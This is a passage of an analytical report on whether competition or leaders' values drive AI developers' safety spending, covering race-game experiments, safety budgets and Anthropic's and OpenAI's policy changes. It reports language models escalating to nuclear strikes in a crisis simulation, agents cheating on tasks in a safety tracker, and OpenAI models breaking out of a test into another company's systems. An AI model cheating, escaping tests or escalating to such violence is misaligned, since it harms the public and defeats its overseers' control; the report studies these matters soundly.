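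The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to unsafe development, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about a third higher for each step that player was behind. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe a little more often, if anything. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so this doesn't necessarily mean that a lead makes people reckless.

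### Whether position and history count as structure

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that competitive dynamics matter more than individual attitudes to risk, which seems to support the neorealist account, but their experiment cannot show how much competition adds. Every player had exactly one rival, and there was no group that played alone or against three rivals for comparison. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round whatever the rival did, so a player with no rival might have chosen it for the extra points.

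Players also partly create their own positions and the history of the race. Suppose Ana and Ben start level, and in the first round she chooses Unsafe while he chooses Safe. Ben begins the second round half a step behind a rival who has just chosen Unsafe. He could not have prevented either fact, so to him they are part of the situation. But they result from Ana's decision, and if she had chosen Safe, Ben would have had less reason to choose Unsafe next. Replacing Ana with someone more careful might therefore change how both players behave. In this respect, the players are much more like Kirshner's oligopolists, who shape the conditions they face, than like Waltz's wheat farmers.

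Pairs behaved differently under identical rules. In the researchers' planned regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, a pair one standard deviation above average had more than twice the average odds of unsafe play. This regression also weakens the evidence that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, compared with 1.9 times in the most similar exploratory regression. The smaller effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that were reckless throughout. But since the researchers matched players at random, some pairs may have become reckless because one partner's early moves influenced the other.

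If payoffs had determined behaviour, the three caps should have produced very different races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also presents an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe play in about 99%, 98% and 2% of choices under the three caps. People's choices were far from these predictions. The model fits them better when strategies respond only weakly to payoffs and there is more random behaviour. Within this game, then, incentives left people a lot of freedom in how they played.

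The experiment's implications for chief executives are less clear. The players spent about 20 minutes competing for a few pounds, and no board could dismiss them. More importantly, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players who cared deeply about harm to the public had no way to show it, although that trait is the one most likely to distinguish one AI executive from another. The experiment therefore showed that differences in players' willingness to gamble with their own money mattered little, but it did not test the purposes and convictions that classical realists have in mind. The finding that people respond to what a rival has just done is the most likely to hold for executives, because researchers have found the same in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

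### AI models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using a tournament that changed the players as well as the situation. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

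Each fictional state started every game with the same forces, one with many more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with the first nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game.

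His clearest evidence that character matters comes from a scenario in which allies are watching to see whether a leader will back down.

| Players | Most aggressive action | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850: threatening to destroy major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575: nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125: announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 40 turns |

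This is very close to the test of replacing the leader while keeping the rival. When a second GPT-5.2 took Claude's place, neither side used nuclear weapons, even though one slowly lost territory throughout the game. Payne takes structural realism to predict that states with similar capabilities will behave alike whoever leads them, and he concludes that "actor characteristics trump structural incentives". But each row of the table is a single game, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings.

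The tournament also provides strong evidence that the situation influenced the models' behavior. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline at which the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its median peak aggression rose from 175 to 900. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

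Neither player sets a deadline, so this report counts deadlines as part of structure. Payne treats them as framing, which he contrasts with material power. His result is therefore a problem for theories in which only the distribution of power matters, and Waltz's is close to being one. It is much weaker evidence that leaders' characters generally matter more than their situations. Payne also points out that the deadlines came with different stories. In one, each model's briefing included a warning that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Such warnings may have contributed as much as the deadlines to the change in GPT-5.2.

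However, deadlines did not affect all the models equally. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without one. The same pressure transformed one model's behavior but barely changed how far Claude would go, as a classical realist would expect when rivalry intensifies. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing. Possible causes include the rule that rewarded the more aggressive side and the similar ways companies train language models.

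### Language models as stand-ins for executives

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the race game from the experiment with volunteers. Over the first five rounds, the models played unsafely between 17% of the time (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on average, compared with 56% for humans. All of them played under the same rules, so character might seem to matter a great deal.

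Each model behaves rather like one person playing repeatedly. When the researchers sorted races by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The gap between two models is therefore more like a gap between two individuals than between two groups of people. It shows that players with very different habits can get very different results under the same rules. Neorealists doubt that people with such different habits would reach the top of competing companies, and experiments on language models can't resolve that question.

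A sentence or two in the prompt can also change how a model plays. When leading in races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described its executive as cautious and 63% if it described a risk-taker. Payne also gave his models scripted personalities, with one president who was "cautious" and "image-conscious" and an opposing premier who was "unpredictable" and had a high tolerance for risk. He had the models play both roles and found that their habits persisted, so the scripts probably don't fully explain their behavior.

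A plausible move also doesn't prove that a model understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The models in the nuclear tournament were far more capable and may not have had the same trouble, but a researcher would need to check before treating their choices as strategy.

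Even a model that understood the game perfectly would differ from an executive in relevant ways. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games because its training rewarded answers that people judged harmless. Chief executives are chosen very differently, by a process that may favour ambition, and can lose their jobs if investors are unhappy. Selection would work through appointment and dismissal, and the tournament includes neither. Substituting machines for people has misled strategists before. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, recounts that when the American military tried using computer models as players in its war games, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased.

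The tournament therefore shows that a fixed balance of power does not always determine the outcome. It provides almost no evidence about how much real executives differ, or how long a board would tolerate an unusual one.

### Role-players who knew the risks

People who already worry about AI have played *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which two teams act as governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two act as companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, sometimes in secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

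Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Company teams told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves, and many left it until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Yet almost every game had at least one team that championed AI safety.

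Five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI and some of whom work on its risks full time. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. If leaders' convictions decided how cautious a company was, one would expect at least a few of these teams to have held back. The facilitators also found that teams playing companies were generally less responsible than those playing either government. People recruited from much the same circles seem to have behaved differently depending on their role, which is some of the better evidence here for the neorealist account.

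The players may instead have raced because they were asked to act as a company such as Microsoft would, and they believed that companies race. If so, the games show how informed people expect AI companies to behave, but they may be weak evidence of how those people would behave if they ran one.

The rules also encouraged racing. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and arranged the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted. Games lasted less than five hours on average. A team that declined to deploy near the end gave up its chance of winning and had no later years to benefit from its caution. Like the deadlines in the nuclear tournament, having a set end may have produced more recklessness than an open-ended contest would.

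The rules and roles stayed broadly the same from game to game while the players changed, but nobody varied the players systematically or compared worried players with unworried ones. The evidence is the recollections of three people who helped design the game, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Four sessions were for AI companies, so some players may have known the industry from the inside, but no player had to answer to a board or shareholders during the game.

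In some games, players agreed to pause before reaching the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider it perhaps less realistic. In the few games with a treaty to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with substantial AI research capacity of its own chose to cheat.

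## What developers spend on safety

Frontier developers disclose little about how much of their budgets goes to safety. Anthropic seems to be the only one that has published what share of its compute goes to safety, and none seems to have published what share of its spending does. Most figures for safety staff come from outsiders.

### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for pacing, his company, Anthropic, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of the company's AI research is now done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. For 13–20 July, Anthropic put safety research at about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development. One of its reasons for tracking compute, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor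 the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Companies have a reason to count safety spending generously, but Anthropic calls this estimate conservative. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the estimate left out work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. Including the classifiers alone could raise the figure substantially, since the hypothetical company that Larsen and Dean describe uses as much compute for them as for all the research in the category that includes safety. A low figure was also not very embarrassing for Anthropic that week, because its chief executive was arguing that safety work needed time to catch up.

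A second figure, 12%, is harder to interpret because two outlets define it differently. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the research that AI agents carry out, which would mean that safety gets twice as large a share of the agents' compute as of research compute overall. EconoTimes reports it as the agents' share of all research compute, in which case it would not measure safety spending.

Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Three researchers spending a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour use hardly any chips. Westover and Sheffield designed their definition of capabilities work for limiting compute, so they treat activities that use little of it as negligible. That makes sense for pacing, but a measure of a company's effort to make its models safe should include the three researchers' work.

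One week's figure is weak evidence even of how Anthropic divides its compute. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute, other research uses 54, and a large training run uses 40. Safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, safety research still uses 6 units, but its share rises to 10% because only 60 units are now counted. July was also unusual because Anthropic had just restored Fable 5 after agreeing with the government to look for security risks, which may have temporarily raised safety spending. With no figure for any other week, outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising or falling. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures.

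Anthropic expects its safety spending numbers to change if AI labs coordinate on the pace of development. If its safety share rose under the same leaders once rivals had slowed down, that would be good evidence that competition had been holding the share down. So far this is only a forecast, from a company that wants such coordination.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI has not published a comparable share, but in July 2023 it promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was set up to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined.

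This promise was vaguer than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount. If the company's total compute doubled every year, the team's share would fall to 2.5% by July 2026 even under the most generous version of the promise, in which it received the full 20% of the 2023 amount each year.

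OpenAI didn't keep that version of the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to the business newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That share matches the version of the promise that left most of the compute to the fourth year, so OpenAI could have argued that the team was on schedule. But in May 2024, ten months after announcing the team, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members.

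Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But when Leike resigned, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Particular executives refused the team's requests. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team its requests had been denied, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who decided. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start.

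If the five are right, a quarrel inside OpenAI changed how much compute the team got while the company's rivals stayed the same, as a classical realist would expect. But even when Sutskever was in favour, the team's compute never came close to the 20% OpenAI had promised. His influence seems to have changed the team's share only within limits well below 20%, and competition for chips from OpenAI's products may have set the upper limit.

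It is unclear how much the company's safety work shrank overall. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described putting more weight on testing models under development and less on theories about how to control future ones. A company that moves compute from theory to testing might still devote the same share of its compute to safety, although researchers like Leike would say it had given up the more important part. OpenAI later set up a seven-person mission alignment team to promote its goal of benefiting humanity, then disbanded that too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

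The closest thing to a current compute figure for OpenAI is also 20%. In August 2026, the month it paused some of its training, the company said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, says that OpenAI won't bill its customers for this. Monitoring's share of OpenAI's research compute depends on how much of that compute the system covers. If it covers a tenth, monitoring takes about 2% of the new total, and if it covers half, about 9%. Neither percentage is comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because that figure leaves out classifiers, which resemble monitoring.

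### Counting people

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the total as about 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%.

About 200 of the 373 safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. OpenAI's lead over those two combined is surprising given Anthropic's reputation for safety, though OpenAI may simply have more staff of every kind. At xAI, safety staff made up much less than 3.4% of the workforce, since three people would reach that share only if the company had fewer than 90 employees, and it has many more.

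Mentat points out that the count has no stated definition of safety, which matters when comparing it with earlier figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was counting people who worked on a specific long-term problem, while Olson's 200 probably includes many who work on the safety of current products, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in under two years.

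The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) could produce a better count. It asks each company for the number of full-time technical staff on each of its safety teams, with each person counted once and immediate product safety separated from longer-term research. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-team and safeguards teams in its reply but gave no numbers.

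Headcount is also becoming a worse measure as AI systems take over more of the work, because a lab could now expand its safety efforts considerably without hiring anyone. IT之家 reports that Anthropic estimates its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's monitoring software flags around 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for closer review each week, and only the 50 or so most urgent reach a human reviewer.

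### Money, and the developers with no figures

Anthropic states on the cover of its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI. It gives no figure there for what this costs. Accounting rules require a company to report its research spending, but not to separate out safety research. Mowshowitz lists ten main lessons from his close reading of the prospectus, and none is about the size of a safety budget. He thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It may be doing so partly to attract investors, since the prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares.

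No public figures seem to exist for the share of compute or money that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer spends on safety. OpenAI's account of its own research, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out eleven days before Anthropic's, but it is mostly about how much coding agents have sped up OpenAI's researchers.

| Developer | Compute | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of research and development compute, 13–20 July 2026 | About 170 together with Google DeepMind | None known |
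| OpenAI | Reportedly 1–2% for the Superalignment team, 2023–24; monitoring adds about 20% to the work it covers, 2026 | About 200 | None known |
| Google DeepMind | None known | About 170 together with Anthropic | None known |
| xAI | None known | Two or three | None known |
| Meta | None known | None known | None known |
| Chinese developers | None known | None known | None known |

Anthropic's 6% covers all of its safety research in 2026, while OpenAI's 1–2% covers only one of the safety teams it had more than two years earlier. The difference between these figures therefore doesn't show that Anthropic tries several times as hard as OpenAI.

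### Grades and cheating rates

Since there are so few budgets to compare, another approach is to compare the results of developers' spending. Twice a year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ or a C in the December 2025 edition. The next five, in order, were xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all with a D or D−.

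Anthropic came first again in the summer 2026 edition, in which seven experts graded nine companies. It led in five of the six categories, though the panel criticised its military work (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). The industry as a whole still did badly on existential threats (AFP, 2026, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*).

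These grades don't fit the idea that fear for survival keeps safety spending down. If it did, the labs with rich parent companies should get the best grades. But Meta and Alibaba, which are very profitable, were in the D range, while OpenAI, which loses billions of dollars a quarter, was near the top. However, the panel relied on public documents and on survey answers from five of the eight companies, and Meta was the only American company that didn't answer. A company that tells outsiders little may get a low grade however much it spends on safety, and one that publishes a good whistleblowing policy can improve its grade while spending almost nothing.

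In the December edition, all eight companies got a D or an F for existential safety, the most uniform result. A neorealist would predict that every lab would do poorly, whoever ran it and however rich it was. But one would also expect this result if a company bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, or if nobody yet knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, in which case even a lab that spent half its compute on the problem might get a D.

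Published research is another indirect measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a robust downward trend in the share of Anthropic's published research that concerns safety. If publications reflect effort, Anthropic is becoming more like its competitors, as neorealists expect of firms under the same pressure. But the article also raises the possibility that people who build products such as Claude Code have started to publish more, in which case Anthropic's safety researchers could be doing as much as ever.

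In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, the company found large differences in how often AI agents cheated on tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
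| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Both accounts have trouble explaining the results for the two Google models. One model cheated almost eight times as often as the other, a gap of 54.8 percentage points, which is wider than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's (50.1 points). Differences in leaders' values can't explain this, and neither can differences in the competition that Google as a whole faces, because both models come from the same company, with the same leadership, rivals and rich parent.

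Both theories can explain the gap between the two models after the fact, but neither would have predicted it. A neorealist could say that cheap, fast models like those in Google's Flash line face harsher competition than its best models do. A classical realist could say that Google's leaders pay attention to the flagship and leave the cheaper models to others. The gap may simply come from a difference in the models' size or training, and in that case a single model's cheating rate reveals little about how hard its developer tries.

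The two measures also rank developers differently. Anthropic comes first in the AI Safety Index, but its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. Customers have an obvious reason to dislike agents that cheat, so competition probably rewards work to prevent cheating more than work on rare catastrophes. OpenAI's 0.8% cheating rate could reflect concern for safety or demand from customers who want their tasks done properly.

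### Is the level low everywhere?

The known shares of compute and staff devoted to safety are all below 10 percent, as expected if competition leaves developers no alternative. But the same should then be true of every lab in close competition, and a current compute figure is available for only one of them.

That one lab, Anthropic, is a fairly hard case for classical realists. It presents itself as a safety company, and its founders will keep most of the voting power after the share sale. According to its prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake will also generally be able to elect most of the board. One would expect its leaders, if any, to be free to choose a high safety share, so a share of 6% counts somewhat in favour of the neorealist account.

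One objection is that Anthropic's safety researchers may have no good use for more chips, though Amodei's call for more prudence suggests he didn't think the company's efforts were sufficient. Another objection is that the founders may have chosen 6% because they believed a safety company has to stay at the frontier to be influential. In that case, they chose a strategy that required most of the compute. A neorealist would reply that every lab ends up with a strategy like this, whatever its founders intended.

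The result also depends on what counts as safety work. Suppose that, besides the 6%, a company puts 20% of its research compute into training that makes its models both more reliable and easier to sell. Its safety share is 6% if that training is excluded and 26%, which no longer looks low, if it is included.

The choice of denominator can have an even larger effect. Larsen and Dean's imaginary company moves most of its capabilities research compute to other uses. The category that includes safety research grows from 4% to 11% of all compute, less than a threefold increase. But capabilities research shrinks from 64% to 19%, so the same category's share of research compute rises from about 6% to 37%. A reader who saw only its share of research compute might think the company had increased its safety research sixfold.

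### Is 2% close to 6%?

The spread test requires at least two similarly placed labs that measure the same thing in the same way, and none currently exist. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. With several years of these reports, one could run the test properly.

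The staff figures come closest to measuring safety spending, and they favour the classical realists. OpenAI has 200 safety staff and xAI has two or three, a gap too large for any reasonable definition of safety staff to explain. But xAI may be in a different competitive position, since a lab that is trying to catch up has reasons to neglect safety that OpenAI doesn't have. The three leading labs have similar Index grades, C+ or C, as neorealists would expect.

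Even with perfect figures, people could disagree about whether labs differ widely in their safety spending. Suppose, purely for illustration, that audits found that one lab put 6% of its research compute into safety and another put in 2%. A neorealist could accurately say that the labs are nearly alike, because both use more than 90% of their research compute for other things. A classical realist could just as accurately say that the first lab devotes three times as large a share to safety as the second.

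Estimating how much extra safety work slows a lab helps in choosing between the two explanations. A lab that uses 2% of its research compute for safety has 98 units out of 100 left for other work, and a lab that uses 6% has 94, about 4% less. If research compute doubles every year and progress depends on it, the more careful lab is about three weeks behind. A company that fears falling behind might worry about even three weeks. Still, it would be hard to argue that competition forces a lab to stay at 2% when it could triple its safety research and lose only about three weeks.

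OpenAI's monitoring system is some evidence that labs can spend this much on safety. If the system covers even a quarter of the company's research compute, it uses about 5% of the total with monitoring included, which is more than the four-point gap between the hypothetical labs. But OpenAI added the system after some of its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, so it may have been protecting itself from a worse loss.

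Larger safety shares would put a lab much further behind. On the same assumptions, a lab spending 20% would be nearly three months behind one spending 6%, and a lab spending a third would be about six months behind. In Gan's model of the race, each month's lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by roughly 8%. At that rate, a three-week lead improves the odds by about 6%, and a six-month lead by more than half. Competition may therefore do much more to explain why no lab is known to spend a third of its research compute on safety than why one might spend 2% and another 6%.

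Shares also don't show how much compute a lab has in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so even 1% of OpenAI's compute was at least a thousandth of the world's. If the lab at 2% had three times the research compute of the lab at 6%, their safety researchers would have the same number of chips. A classical realist who measured leaders' priorities by shares would call the first lab careless, even though both labs would be doing the same amount of safety research.

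## What developers did when pressure or leadership changed

Too few labs publish the share of their resources they devote to safety for outsiders to see how it changes when a lab gets a new leader or a rival weakens. There is a better record of decisions that can be dated, and most of the well-documented ones were made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have stopped training or held back a model more than once.

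### The attempt to replace Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It didn't need investors' permission, because a nonprofit controlled the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts that the founders had trusted a nonprofit with advanced AI more than a business like Google. The second interim chief executive the board appointed, Emmett Shear, had said publicly that AI development should slow down a great deal. For a few days, the situation came close to the replacement test, since OpenAI had a new leader but the same rivals, chips and investors. But almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, and he was back by 22 November.

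None of the formal models of the race includes staff and investors who can walk away. At OpenAI, they reversed the board's decision to dismiss Altman in five days, which is how a neorealist would expect selection to work on leaders. It is less clear that they would have reversed a decision to spend more on safety. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and Shear said the board had not dismissed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Many employees also owned shares whose value depended on the company staying intact.

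The following months are a better test, because Altman stayed while the board above him changed. Fortune reported that three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their seats. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that people who worked on AGI safety were then "increasingly marginalized". He thought Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power, though he admitted he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes.

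OpenAI lost safety staff for most of the next year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and the company broke up their Superalignment team. Two weeks later it set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. Altman was a member, so he would help judge his own company. In the same announcement, OpenAI revealed that it was already training its next frontier model (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the people working on AGI safety had left by August. Miles Brundage left in October. He had led a team working on policies to help the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

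Classical realists can fairly call this a lasting shift towards the priorities of the people who won. A neorealist can answer that OpenAI's old board was unusual for an AI company, and that its defeat brought OpenAI into line with the others. Competition was also growing while the safety researchers were leaving. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 the following March.

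Anthropic hired Leike within weeks of his resignation from OpenAI, although it had less money than OpenAI at the time. If competition had forced OpenAI to do without people like him, it should have forced Anthropic to do without them too. This favours the classical realists only modestly, because a reputation for safety helps a lab to recruit, so competition could also explain the hire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down then usually became much more interested in that practice.

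Whether OpenAI was underinvesting by its own standard also depends on what its leaders believed. Well-known AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, consider AI's threat to humanity overhyped. A chief executive who agreed with them could let an AGI safety team shrink without thinking he had neglected anything. OpenAI would still have broken its promise of 20% of its compute.

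### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Since September 2023, Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy listed the protections required for certain capabilities. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needed defences against misuse and against theft by most criminals. If the defences against theft weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training of any equally capable model.

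The company expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on those defences. Developers rarely estimate how many staff a precaution requires, though this estimate covers security rather than safety research.

On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this text with a new one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Matter | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or withdraws the model | No general promise to pause |
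| Defences against theft by states | Anthropic must have them for its most capable future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold; the new one is AI that could double the pace of AI progress |
| Plans for better safeguards | Higher tiers of protection, mostly still undefined | A public roadmap of goals, which do not bind the company |
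| Public account of overall risk | Summaries of reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which people most fear a race to the bottom.

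Anthropic's promised delays now depend on how strong it is and what its rivals do, which closely fits neorealism. Semafor reports that the executive who explained the change to TIME cited competitors "blazing ahead" as part of the reason.

However, the old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards instead and will strengthen them if others are careful. Few people had noticed the footnote. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the old pledge as a promise to stop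 building if the models advanced beyond the company's ability to control them.

Anthropic also acted before the pressure arrived. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. A company can respond to competitive structure in advance, as states do when they arm against a rising neighbour. But someone has to judge how likely the danger is, and another chief executive might have kept the promise until that situation arose.

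Competition also can't explain why Anthropic didn't adopt modest commitments that would have bound it whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or investment for the safety goals in the roadmap, or a rule that the board must approve the most capable models before release. Neither would have weakened the company's competitive position much. But some of the old requirements may have been impossible to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the highest standard of security against theft isn't currently possible. If so, neither rivalry nor a leader's preferences explains its absence.

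Anthropic lost some trust over the change but kept its existing safeguards. It revised the policy four more times by 8 July, but the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors. By October, though, Anthropic was planning a new framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

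### Four months without Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after it withdrew the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it was holding back a model called Claude Mythos. The model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched in June, only about nine weeks after the announcement, so he was probably counting from the date when Mythos was ready.

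Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it lost. Amodei writes that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so four months could be a lab's entire lead. He also counts Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control among its sacrifices, but that is harder to assess because the American government wanted much the same thing.

Amodei told a similar story about the first version of Claude in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that Anthropic had delayed it by roughly six months because the company wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. OpenAI has had the larger consumer business ever since, so the delay may have been expensive. Anthropic may have fallen behind in 2023, as Waltz would expect, but it went on to lead the market for business coding tools.

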